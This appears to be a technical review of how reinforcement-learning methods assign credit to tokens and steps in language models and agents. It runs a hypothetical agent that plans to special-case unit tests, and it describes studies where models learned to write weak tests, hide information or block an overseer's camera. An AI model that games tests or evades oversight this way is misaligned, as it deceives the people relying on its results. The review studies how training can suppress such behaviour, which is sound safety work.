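HICRA's gains don't show that softer penalties help, because the rule also strengthens rewards on planning tokens. Wang and colleagues compare it with GRPO, other recipes and an entropy bonus on all tokens. They could have separated the two effects by also testing a version that multiplied both rewards and penalties on planning tokens by 1.2.

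### Planning tokens and high-entropy tokens

The phrase list also allows a direct comparison between planning tokens and the forking tokens of the previous section. Wang and colleagues found that more than half of planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but that fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Planning tokens therefore make up less than 6% of all tokens.

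An entropy mask would therefore keep most planning tokens, but they would make up less than 10% of the tokens it kept. Wang and colleagues think much of the rest reflects variation in phrasing or calculation. The filler word in the calendar example fits this explanation, because it passed the mask without affecting the outcome.

A phrase list has a clear advantage for penalties because it doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. If the calendar agent opens with the same listed phrase in 99% of its runs, the list still identifies it.

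The method misses phrases that would distinguish an honest plan from a plan to special-case the tests. It selects only phrases that are common across many problems, so its list contains "a simpler approach is", which can appear in both kinds of plan, but nothing like "match the expected outputs", which would reveal the special-casing. The corpus also contains only correct maths solutions, so the list was unlikely to include phrases about cheating on tests.

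### Cutting the weight on reasoning

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* starts from the finding that action tokens made up only 2.6% to 15.3% of what its agents wrote before training. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole), 4×4 Sudoku and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

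The proposed method, ActFocus, gives each reasoning token a weight of 0.1 and each action token a weight between 1 and 1.5. The weight is higher where a frozen copy of the starting model is more uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is called energy:

E = −log Σ exp(logit of v), summed over every possible next token v

ActFocus multiplies the ordinary update by these weights, then divides by their sum. Because of the division, it mostly raises the weight of action tokens rather than lowering the weight of reasoning tokens. On Sokoban with the largest model, about 4% of tokens were actions. If the action tokens have an average weight of 1.25, then after the division an action token gets about 8.6 times the weight it had under uniform credit, and a reasoning token keeps about 0.7 of its weight.

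These are the success rates at the end of training, first with uniform weights and then with ActFocus:

| Task and model size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 26.2 → 37.5 | 0.0 → 23.2 |
| FrozenLake, 3 billion | 16.6 → 27.0 | 12.5 → 6.8 |
| Sudoku, 1.5 billion | 81.2 → 95.7 | 15.8 → 79.5 |
| WebShop, right product, 3 billion | 22.7 → 36.7 | 14.1 → 51.6 |

Adding ActFocus to PPO gave better results in every comparison, including those with smaller models. Adding it to GRPO gave worse results on FrozenLake, and its largest gains with GRPO came from preventing a collapse. On WebShop, plain GRPO reached 44.9% before falling to 14.1%, so ActFocus led by 37.5 points at the end but by only 6.7 points when comparing each method's best score.

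The ablations support a more moderate conclusion than the headline method suggests. The best weight for reasoning was 0.1 on Sokoban and 0.3 on WebShop, where training eventually collapsed when reasoning got no weight. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* explains that shopping requires the agent to keep improving its reasoning, for instance when it rewrites a search or compares products.

A second set of WebShop runs varied how strongly energy affects the action weights. Success was 29.7% with no energy adjustment, compared with 22.7% for uniform credit. It rose to 36.7% at the standard strength and 39.8% at twice that, then fell to 25.4% at four times the standard strength. Each figure comes from 256 test runs, which gives a standard error of about three points, so the overall rise and fall is more trustworthy than the exact optimum.

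### What the correlation can show

The case for ActFocus also rests on a correlation between score variance and token energy. For each Sokoban prompt, the researchers ran the agent 16 times and computed the variance of the scores, which is high when the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The rank correlation between this variance and the average energy of the action tokens in those runs was 0.537, while for reasoning tokens it was about zero. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* concludes that the useful training signal is concentrated in the actions.

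Prompts where the model is unsure of its moves are also prompts with mixed results. This comparison is between prompts, so it doesn't show which token decided the outcome of any one run.

Averaging also puts reasoning at a disadvantage. In Sokoban, about 8 of 202 tokens were actions. If one word among the other 194 set the plan, its energy would hardly affect the average for reasoning, however much the plan mattered. It would be fairer to pick out the planning tokens first, or to replace one plan with another and let the agent continue.

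Energy also reflects more than uncertainty. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper treats this extra information as an advantage, and energy did beat entropy on WebShop, 36.7% to 30.9%. But the extra information makes the correlation harder to interpret.

My main doubt is about how much the plan had already settled before the model acted. If a plan fully determines the action, the action is almost certain once the model has written the plan. Suppose plan A in the calendar example always led to the edit and plan B never did. Writing the plan would then resolve all the uncertainty about the penalty before the model reached the edit. I would expect uncertain actions from agents whose reasoning doesn't settle what they do.

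In the paper's sample Sokoban run, the agent writes that the target is directly above the player, when the target is at the bottom of the board. One turn later it writes that the box is now on the target, although the box hasn't moved. Rewarding or penalising such reasoning can't teach the agent much about Sokoban.

Training may make this worse. *RAGEN-2* (2026) found that agents trained with reinforcement learning come to produce fluent reasoning that depends less and less on the problem. This happened before success rates fell, and entropy didn't reveal it because the reasoning still varied from run to run.

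### Following attention to the answer

A different approach tries to measure influence inside the model. When a language model writes a new token, it draws on earlier tokens through attention, which assigns each of them a weight. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowTracer, a method that uses these weights to trace paths from the question to the final answer.

Let W(i, k) be the attention that a later token k pays to token i. FlowTracer first works backwards from the answer and computes how much of each token's influence gets there:

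h(i) = Σ W(i, k) × h(k), with h = 1 for tokens in the answer

FlowTracer then replaces each W(i, k) with W(i, k) × h(k) / h(i), so that the weights leaving a token add up to 1 and paths that never reach the answer get nothing. Suppose two later tokens attend to token i, one with a weight of 0.6 and the other with 0.2, but no path from the first reaches the answer. All of token i's flow then goes through the second. Finally, it sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and records how much passes through each token. The 40% of tokens with the most flow get 1.5 times the usual advantage, for both rewards and penalties.

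Dong and colleagues tested whether high-flow tokens matter by blocking the attention paid to 20% of the tokens in a response and letting the model regenerate the rest. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases for high-flow tokens, 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow tokens. This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence of influence than a correlation would be.

The high-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names. Nouns and verbs were more common among low-flow tokens. With a 4-billion-parameter model and short responses, FlowTracer raised the average maths score from 37.1 to 39.4. Boosting only structural delimiters, such as punctuation, gave 38.8, and boosting only content words gave 37.6.

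A token can carry a lot of information without being where the model made a choice. For example, the model's representation of a full stop may summarise the preceding sentence, and the model can use that summary when it generates later tokens. Penalising the full stop makes it less likely in that context, but affects the plan in the sentence only through the parameters shared across tokens.

With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the method raised the average from 44.8 to 48.6 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 50.3 to 52.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Boosting high-entropy tokens instead gave 44.5 and 49.2. But the method is sensitive to its settings. Multiplying the advantage by 2 instead of 1.5 lowered the smaller model's short-response average to 33.3, well below plain GRPO. The random and high-entropy controls also need checking, because their scores for Llama-3.1-8B are identical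 on all five benchmarks.

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, has a method that comes closer to HICRA's idea of planning. It looks for "preplan" tokens, where the model attends further back in the text as it begins a new phrase, and "anchor" tokens, which later tokens keep attending to. Entropy at the preplan positions averaged 0.36, compared with 0.24 expected by chance. Boosting both kinds of token raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 39.4 to 43.2 on short responses, while boosting high-entropy tokens gave 40.1. This agrees with the phrase-list finding that planning and uncertainty overlap but aren't the same.

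### Why the results disagree

HICRA and ActFocus do not directly contradict each other, because they compare different groups of tokens. HICRA compares planning tokens with the rest of the reasoning in maths responses, which have no tool calls. ActFocus compares all the reasoning, including any planning, with the actions. Neither paper's results are evidence against giving high weights to both planning and action tokens and a low weight to the rest.

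*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which proposes a method for agents, separates the question of how much credit an action deserves from the question of which of its tokens should receive it. HICRA and ActFocus address the second question and take the amount of credit as given.

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. In Sokoban, the agent sees the board again every turn, so good moves can make up for having no plan, and the prompt limits it to 100 words. WebShop needs more reasoning, and its best reasoning weight was higher. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) adjusts for this need turn by turn. It identifies the turns in successful runs where the agent's reasoning was unnecessary, then removes that reasoning from the update but keeps the actions.

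Model quality probably matters too. Wang and colleagues say that extra weight on planning helps once a model can execute reliably, and the small agents in the ActFocus experiments may not have been able to do so. Zhang predicts in a survey that the difference between strategy and routine execution will matter even more for agents than for maths, which may be true of agents that can follow a strategy.

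Action-focused training has also been used on a strong model. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on its action tokens, with a penalty to keep its reasoning close to the original. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command line, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. The paper used supervised training on examples rather than reinforcement learning. It focused on actions because the model already reasoned well but kept making small mistakes when it acted, which is the opposite of the reason for doing so with weak models. That argument doesn't apply when the reasoning itself contains the bad plan.

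*SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both ideas in one agent. Its agent plans in separate messages, each of which hands out a subtask or finishes the job, so the planning tokens can be identified without guessing. Planning tokens get the full advantage, positive or negative. Execution tokens get only positive advantages, along with token-by-token feedback from a stronger teacher model. On search and question-answering tasks, this scored 46.1%, compared with 45.0% when execution tokens were also penalized. The difference is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that removing the penalties helps. *HiPER* (2026) uses a similar division between planning and execution and computes a separate advantage for each.

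Wu and colleagues also tried multiplying every planning advantage by 1.6, which raised accuracy only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Comparing runs that had the same history but chose different subtasks, a kind of estimate covered in the next section, raised it to 46.1%. At least for this agent, knowing which plans were bad helped more than weighting all plans heavily.

I think most of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and models, and that the ActFocus correlation is little evidence about plans either way. A direct test would compare both weightings on one capable agent doing long tasks.

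### What each weighting does to a penalised plan

Suppose a special-casing run in the calendar example has an advantage of −1. One more method belongs in the comparison. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPDisCo*, train agents with separate rewards for reasoning and for actions, so a penalty for an action gives the reasoning no direct push. The weights would be:

| Method | Plan | Edit |
|---|---|---|
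| Uniform credit | −1 | −1 |
| HICRA | −0.8 for listed phrases, otherwise −1 | −1 |
| ActFocus, before dividing by the total | −0.1 | −1 to −1.5 |
| FlowTracer | −1.5 for high-flow tokens, otherwise −1 | The same rule |
| SCAD | −1, plus the comparison between runs | 0, plus the teacher's feedback |
| MCPDisCo | 0 | −1 |

The FlowTracer row is hypothetical because the method needs a clearly marked final answer and Dong and colleagues haven't extended it to runs with tool calls.

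HICRA's softer penalty matters less than the table suggests, because the alternative plan may get a bonus too. If each plan has a 50% probability, the extra term averages +0.106 for plan A and +0.092 for plan B. When the list contains both plans, the extra term changes the average push on plan A's logit only from −0.175 to −0.172. When the list contains only plan A, the extra term weakens that push by about 15%.

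The bonus does more harm when a plan is only slightly worse than the alternative. If a listed phrase leads to a penalty in 50% of runs and an equally common unlisted one in 45%, the bonus for the listed phrase is about 0.1. That is twice the difference in score, so training makes the worse option more likely. A similar problem arises when every run in a group opens with the same plan. In the earlier example, four runs opened with plan A, the check caught one, and the pushes on the plan cancelled out. HICRA changes the advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, from −0.75 for the caught run and +0.25 for each of the others to −0.6 and +0.3, so the net push makes plan A more likely.

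ActFocus has a much larger effect. The earlier calculation, repeated with a weight of 0.1 on the plan and 1.25 on the edit, gives these results once special-casing has fallen from 45% of runs to about 10%:

| | Equal weights | ActFocus weights |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that adopt plan A | 11% | 44% |
| Plan A runs that end in the edit | 61% | 18% |

The agent special-cases equally rarely in both columns, but with ActFocus it still plans to almost as often as before training. The entrenched agent shows the same pattern, but here the trainer's choice of weights causes it.

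SCAD's rule instead keeps the whole penalty on the plan. The edit still becomes less likely, because runs in which the agent declines to make it have positive advantages. Ignoring the teacher, the average push on the edit after plan A is −0.036 instead of −0.08.

As before, these figures leave out the effect of shared parameters. Because the parameters are shared, even a weight of 0 doesn't guarantee that the plan stays the same. Du and colleagues give this sharing as one reason why separate rewards don't make reasoning and action independent.

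Putting the full penalty on reasoning can also do harm. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) edits responses during training to remove unnecessary thinking, so an original response and its edited version share an opening. The method normally excludes that opening from the original's update. Without this exclusion, the model wrote much less early thinking and its accuracy later fell, which the paper attributes to negative credit reaching sound reasoning.

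## Estimating what each token or step contributed

Entropy masks and lists of planning phrases set a token's weight without measuring whether the token helped or hurt in that particular response. The most direct way to measure this is to have the model continue the response several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then compare how often it succeeds. The difference estimates how much the step changed the chance of success.

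### Restarting from the middle of a response

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, built a training method on this idea. It keeps PPO's update but replaces the critic's predictions with counts. At each boundary between reasoning steps, the current model writes K fresh continuations, and their average score estimates V, the expected score at that point. Then:

step's advantage = V just after the step − V just before it

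Every token in the step gets this number. The continuations serve only to estimate V, and the model doesn't train on them.

Suppose a model is halfway through a maths problem, and 8 of 10 continuations from that point reach the right answer. It then drops a minus sign, and only 2 of 10 continuations from there succeed. The step's estimated contribution is the change in success rate, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

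Ten continuations give a rough estimate. If the true success rate is θ, the average of K scores has variance θ(1 − θ)/K. For success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the standard error is √(0.16/10) = 0.13 for each average and 0.18 for the difference between them. The difference of −0.6 is therefore clearly negative, but a step whose true effect is to lower the chance of success by 0.1 would often look neutral or helpful. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 130 continuations at each point.

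In one problem from *VinePPO*, the model has to find a/b when (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. Its estimated chance of success was 0.4 until it expanded the product, and 1.0 from then on. A step's advantage is the change in this estimate, so that step had an advantage of +0.6 and the others had zero. Most steps in the paper's tests had an advantage near zero.

These are the accuracies after training on two sets of maths problems:

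| Model and problems | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

The comparison with PPO is better controlled than most in this field, because the two methods differ only in how they estimate V, and Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned the shared settings for PPO. They used nine continuations per point. On MATH, the smaller model scored 21.2 with three continuations and 19.9 with one, both above PPO.

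Generating the extra text made each training iteration up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

They also checked PPO's critic against averages over 256 continuations. The critic looked well trained by the usual measure of fit, but for most of the run it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. So a critic can predict scores fairly well overall and still be nearly useless for telling steps apart.

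The responses in these tests were short, and the computation needed grows quickly with length. Each continuation covers only the rest of the response, so K continuations per step add up to roughly K × (number of steps) / 2 full responses. With nine continuations per step, that is about 45 extra responses for a ten-step solution and 450 for a hundred-step one.

For the calendar agent, resampling would give the same average update (before clipping) as uniform credit, and only the noise would differ. Plan A's credit is −0.35 when the agent picks it half the time, but only −0.007 when the agent picks it 99% of the time, because nearly all continuations sampled from before the plan then include plan A again. With ten continuations per point, the sampling error is about 25 times the size of the −0.007 credit.

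### Larger pieces, and pieces taken out

Restarting at fewer points takes less compute. Zhang describes SPO, which divides a response where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to the next and estimates one advantage per segment. TEMPO instead branches the response into a tree at decision points and passes the scores at the ends of the branches back up the tree.

SCAR uses the Shapley value from game theory to assign credit. Each segment of the response is credited with its average effect on the score over every order in which the segments could be added. The credits add up to the total score, and a segment that never changes the score gets zero. An exact calculation for ten segments requires scoring 1,024 combinations, so SCAR samples some of them.

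Suppose someone applied this to a special-casing run, with the plan and the edit as two of the segments and a scorer that evaluates only the code. Any combination of segments would score −1 if it included the edit and 0 otherwise. The edit would therefore get the whole −1 and the plan would get 0, whereas resampling gave the same plan −0.35.

The two answers differ because removing a piece and keeping the rest measures only that piece's effect on the scorer. Restarting also captures its effect on what the model writes next, and a plan does nearly all its harm through that later text. A trainer who wants to penalise plans therefore has reason to be wary of any estimate that holds the later text fixed.

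### Traces without a critic

In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) try to get the benefit of PPO's λ without a critic or extra generation. They use an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent choices that lets feedback at one token also update the tokens before it. They prove that PPO's update can be written this way, with the error δ at each token updating that token with weight 1, the one before it with weight λ, the one before that with λ², and so on. Without a critic to supply δ, they use GRPO's advantage A in its place at every token.

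Adding up the contributions shows what happens to the weights. At the first step on a batch, a token with m tokens after it gets:

A × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵐ) = A × (1 − λᵐ⁺¹) / (1 − λ)

With λ at 0.99, the last token gets A, a token with 99 others after it gets 63 × A, and tokens much further from the end get nearly 100 × A. Most tokens in a long response therefore still get almost equal credit, while those near the end get less. A second version multiplies each token's loss by the trace built up so far, which gives A to the first token and nearly 100 × A to late ones.

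Parthasarathi and colleagues report that all their versions beat GRPO. The average gain over five maths benchmarks was more than 3 points, and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, with no noticeable difference in training time. But scores improved whether a version favoured the beginning or the end of the response, so it is hard to attribute the gain to credit reaching the right tokens. The traces also make the whole update larger relative to any KL term, which may explain part of the gain.

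For a penalty, the choice of version matters a lot. The twentieth token of a long response would get nearly 100 × A under the first version and 18 × A under the second, so the second would penalize an early plan much less.

### Models that score steps

A process reward model is trained on the results of resampling done in advance. Math-Shepherd, an early example in Zhang's survey, samples continuations from each step of many solutions and labels a step correct if enough of its continuations reach the right answer. A model trained on these labels can score a new step in one pass.

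The trainer still has to combine the step scores. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Adding up the scores from each step onward gives the first step 2.8, and ten more safe but useless steps scoring 0.9 each would raise that to 11.8. PURE instead uses the lowest score from each step onward. The first three steps then get 0.1 and the last gets 0.9, and padding doesn't raise these values. A plan that comes before a bad step also gets that step's low score, even if the plan looked fine.

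Step scores are harder to get for agents. A search query is hard to judge before its results come back, and labelling by continuation means running the environment repeatedly. AgentPRM avoids the reruns by training each step's prediction towards the prediction for the next step, as a critic does, and reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling by continuation. CAPO has the language model critique each of its own steps, though it may overrate them.

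Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, get token weights from an ordinary reward model, one that scores only whole responses. A single backward pass estimates how much the reward would change if each token became more likely. Call this estimate d. In a response of T tokens, each token's weight is:

T × softmax(A × d / τ)

The parameter τ controls how uneven the weights can get, and they always average 1. In a response with a negative advantage, most of the penalty goes to the tokens with the lowest d. The method beat GRPO in all four settings that Hu and colleagues tried, which used general instructions rather than maths. It needs a differentiable reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy, so it can't use unit tests. It also holds the rest of the response fixed, so it singles out a plan only if the reward model receives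 the plan as input and gives it a low score.

### Two meanings of a sensitive token

Li and colleagues' method for maths problems blanks out one token at a time, measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change, and gives more weight to tokens that change them more. With the blanked versions run in parallel, training took 4.2 times as long per token as plain GRPO. It would have taken 18.7 times as long if they had been run one by one. A gradient-based shortcut reduced this to 1.4 times and kept most of the method's gain.

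The scores were checked with a kind of restart. In 500 responses, tokens were replaced with the model's second choice, and the model wrote the rest of the response from there. A token counted as pivotal if replacing it changed the result from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Both versions of the method identified more of the pivotal tokens than entropy did.

The results were sensitive to how tokens were weighted. Plain GRPO scored 75.8 on the MATH500 benchmark. The gradient version scored 78.1 when it boosted tokens above a low threshold and reduced the others, but 74.2 when the threshold was high. When it boosted tokens without reducing the others, it scored 61.3 and the run became unstable.

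*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) gives less weight to tokens whose probabilities are more sensitive to what the model is told about the solution. The method takes a finished response and recomputes each token's probability twice, once after telling the model that the solution is correct and brilliant, and once after telling it that the solution is wrong and terrible. Other researchers had used such shifts as a training signal, assuming that they show which tokens lead to the right answer.

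If that were so, the two messages should push tokens in opposite directions. In 400 responses to 100 maths problems, more than 80% of tokens barely moved under either message. Of those that moved under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. The biggest shifts were at words like "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", which the model could easily swap for others, while digits and operators hardly moved. He et al. conclude that the shift shows how easily an outside remark changes the choice of word, but little about what the word contributed.

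Their method, counterfactual sensitivity credit reallocation (CSCR), therefore takes a little weight away from these tokens. If s is the larger of a token's two shifts in log-probability, a token with s below 0.05 keeps a weight of 1, and any other gets:

1 − 0.2 × (1 − e^(−10(s − 0.05)))

A shift of 0.15 gives a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. CSCR then rescales the weights so that the response keeps its total credit. The average score over five competition benchmarks rose from 49.0 with GRPO to 53.7 with CSCR for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 71.2 to 73.3 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

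The ablations make this explanation less convincing. Raising the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO, though by less than lowering it did. Lowering it by up to 50%, however, made training collapse. Many of the sensitive tokens are also the forking tokens that other methods favour, apparently with success. A small change in either direction seems to help on maths problems, so an accuracy gain is weak evidence that the weights reflect real contributions.

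Training collapsed within about 30 updates when the shift's sign decided whether to reward or penalise a token, even though this reversed the update for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens. This result is much clearer, and it is evidence against using such shifts to choose which tokens to penalise.

### Comparing agents that reach the same state

Several runs of an agent task may pass through the same situation, so the steps they take from there can be compared. GiGPO first compares whole runs, as GRPO does. It then groups the steps that different runs took from the same environment state, such as the same web page, and compares their results within the group. This needs no critic or extra runs. Zhang reports gains over GRPO on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Wu and colleagues similarly compare different subtasks after the same history.

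This works only if states recur exactly. They do in a small shop or a grid, but two coding runs rarely produce identical files and logs.

A more serious problem for penalties is that the environment's state leaves out what the agent has already written. Suppose eight runs of the calendar task have read the tests and changed nothing, so their repositories are identical. Four have written plan A, and they next list the directory and end with −1. The other four have written plan B, and they next open the specification and end with 0. Comparing the eight runs gives listing the directory −0.5 and opening the specification +0.5, although both steps are harmless and the plans caused the difference in reward. Matching on the full text as well would fix this, but far fewer runs would match.

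### Letting a judge point to the steps

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model as a judge to decide which steps mattered. For each task, the judge writes a list of pass-or-fail criteria based on the instructions and what the agent did in six sampled runs. It then marks each run against the list and cites the steps responsible for each verdict. A run's score is (passes − fails) / (passes + fails), and GRPO turns these scores into advantages.

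DRACO then moves each advantage around within its run. A step's quality Q is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. The step's weight w is Q in a run with a positive advantage and 1 − Q in a run with a negative one. If the step has n tokens, the run has N and W is the sum of the weights, each token in the step gets:

A × N × w / (n × W)

Suppose a special-casing run of 800 tokens has an advantage of −1 and three steps. The agent states its plan in 40 tokens, and every criterion citing that step fails. It then reads files in 360 tokens, and the criteria citing that step pass. Finally, it makes the edit in 400 tokens, where one criterion passes and one fails. The steps' weights are 1, 0 and 0.5, so each token gets −13.3 in the plan, 0 in the file reading and −0.67 in the edit. The total is still −800, but the plan receives two thirds of it.

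This rule can also discourage a plan that every run shares. Suppose all four runs in a group open with plan A, and the judge blames the plan in each. With uniform credit, the pushes for and against the plan cancel out, as before. Under DRACO, the plan gets no weight in the runs with positive advantages and some weight in the runs with negative ones, so the net push is against it. The formula implies this effect, but nobody has tested it on an entrenched plan, and it disappears if all four runs get the same score.

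The experiments used Qwen3.6-27B and AppWorld, a simulated set of phone-style apps. These are the shares of tasks completed on the normal and the harder test sets:

| Criteria | Without step credit | With step credit |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list for all tasks | 81.1 and 60.5 | 81.9 and 59.4 |
| A new list for each task | 82.1 and 59.3 | 85.3 and 61.5 |

The model scored 69.4 and 49.7 before training, and 80.0 and 59.9 after GRPO with the real unit tests as the reward. Step credit helped on both test sets only when the criteria were specific to the task, probably because a general criterion gives the judge little reason to cite one step over another.

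Judging cost $1,607 for 100 training steps. When the model judged its own runs, the cost fell to $316 and the score on the normal set fell to 81.1. In a simpler version of self-judging, the model marked as met 30% of the criteria that the stronger judge had marked as failed, which suggests it may be unreliable at assigning penalties. Gandhi and colleagues also note that better results don't establish that credit went to the right steps.

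### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

All of these methods try to trace a late score back to whatever caused it. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead keep later rewards from reaching earlier steps. They worry about multi-step plans that earn a high reward but contain nothing an overseer would recognise as wrong. Without the later rewards, training cannot reinforce the steps that set up such a plan.

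Where ordinary training weights step t by its return, MONA uses only:

the reward at step t + the overseer's approval of step t

The overseer can approve a step because it expects the step to help later, but what actually happens later does not affect that step's update.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them, so weak tests made the second step easier. In a loan-review task, a model could hide information about an applicant in one step and use it in the next. In a grid world, an agent could block a camera and then collect reward the camera would have prevented. Ordinary reinforcement learning led models to learn these exploits, while MONA largely avoided them, even though the overseer couldn't detect them.

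An agent trained this way can't learn from how its plans turn out. A good first step gets credit only if the overseer foresees its value, so the agent does worse on tasks where trial and error would find strategies that the overseer wouldn't.

If the calendar agent's plan and edit were separate steps, MONA would not apply the penalty for the edit to the plan. It also would not apply the reward for passing the tests, which would otherwise reinforce the plan. The plan would become rarer only if the overseer read it and disapproved, or if penalizing the edit also made the plan less likely because the same parameters produce both.

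### What counts as evidence of credit

Zhang sets out when a difference in scores measures a step's effect. The trainer has to restore the state just before the step, run both the original step and a specified alternative from there, and use the same policy for the remaining steps and the same scorer in both cases. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the step's effect compared with that alternative.

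Text logs alone may not even show whether a step's effect was good or bad. Suppose a server is in mode 0 half the time and mode 1 the other half, and the agent can see the mode but the log doesn't record it. The agent uses command 0 in mode 0 and command 1 in mode 1, and every run succeeds. Command 1 might work in both modes and command 0 only in mode 0, in which case always using command 1 would succeed twice as often as always using command 0. Or command 0 might work in both modes and command 1 only in mode 1, which would reverse the comparison. The log is identical in both cases, so no analysis of it can tell them apart.

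By this standard, restarting a maths response is the strongest evidence in this section. However, feeding the text back in may not restore the model's exact internal state, so Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure the noise. Restarting an agent also requires a saved copy of its environment. Some methods, such as HCAPO and C3, instead use a language model to predict how the run would have gone, so their estimates depend on that model. A judge's verdict is a proxy until someone checks it against real reruns.

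The choice of alternative matters most when the agent almost always picks the same plan. If it picks plan A 99% of the time, plan A's advantage over the agent's usual behavior is −0.007. Its advantage over plan B is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, however often the agent picks plan A. To measure this, the trainer has to write plan B into the response and let the agent continue. Using −0.7 as plan A's advantage wouldn't make the average update to its logit much larger, because the factor 1 − p is still 0.01. But every plan A run would then contribute, so the update would no longer depend on the one run in a hundred that picks plan B.

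### Missing controls

Most papers on credit assignment skip some of the checks that would make their gains convincing. Zhang and a second coder reviewed 42 of them in full. Of these, 40 compared the new method with a matched baseline that gives one score per run, and 39 tested the credit component separately. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and compute budget, while 21 partly matched them. Only 21 quantified the extra resources the new method required.

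Of the 42 papers, ten repeated the training itself to see how much results vary, and 21 reported no uncertainty. One of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated the training. The papers aren't a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, many of the gains in this section are between two and five points, and differences between training runs could account for some of them.

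A fair comparison uses equal compute, because the compute used for restarts or judges could generate more ordinary runs instead. Zhang found no systematic comparison of these two uses, and expects finer credit to justify its extra compute as runs get longer. Uniform credit is a reasonable choice when responses are short, runs take little compute and the model already tries several approaches, because averaging over many runs then also identifies which tokens helped. An agent that takes hours per run and nearly always starts with the same plan meets none of these conditions.

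| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | When uniform credit is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling (VinePPO) | Restarts from any point, and an automatic score | Iterations 2 to 5 times slower in tests | More ordinary runs are cheaper than restarts |
| Segments (SPO, TEMPO) | The same, plus sensible places to divide | Less than restarting at every step | The response has only a few steps |
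| Traces (GRPO-λ) | Nothing new | Almost none | Responses are long, since most weights are then nearly equal anyway |
| Process reward model | Step labels that someone can trust | Training and running another model | Nobody can check the steps |
| Blanking out tokens | A clearly marked final answer | 1.4 to 4.2 times the training time per token | The plan matters more than the wording |
| CSCR | Two extra scoring passes per response | Two passes, no new text | A few points of accuracy aren't worth the tuning |
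| Same-state comparison (GiGPO) | States that recur across runs | Almost none | States rarely repeat |
| Judge's citations (DRACO) | A capable judge and specific criteria | $1,607 per 100 steps, or $316 with self-judging | The only criteria are general ones |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | Approval at every step, and some lost performance | Later rewards are safe to learn from |

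## Applying a penalty rather than a reward

Most of the methods so far use the same formula for a penalty as for a reward, changing only the sign, but a penalty affects the other tokens differently. It indicates a token to avoid without indicating, as a reward does, which token should become more likely. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, determines how the lost probability is divided among the other tokens.

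Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model picks the first, and the advantage is −1. The first token's logit falls by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and each of the other logits rises by that token's own probability, so by 0.3 and 0.1. With a step size of 1, this gives the second row of the table:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
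| After a penalty on token 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| After a reward for token 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| After a penalty on token 3 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Token 2 gains most of the probability that token 1 loses. This is more than its proportional share, since a proportional split would have given 0.42 and 0.14.

In the last row, penalising the rare token 3 also makes token 2 less likely, because the logit of token 1 rises twice as much as that of token 2. Ren and Sutherland call this squeezing (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*). A penalty on an unlikely token therefore mostly increases the probability of the token that was already most likely.

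### When the next option is a close variant

Suppose the three options are plans the calendar agent could follow: hard-coding the expected results, reading them from the test file when the function runs, or working out the conversion. The second plan is a close variant of the first, so penalising one run that used the first plan mostly makes the second more likely.

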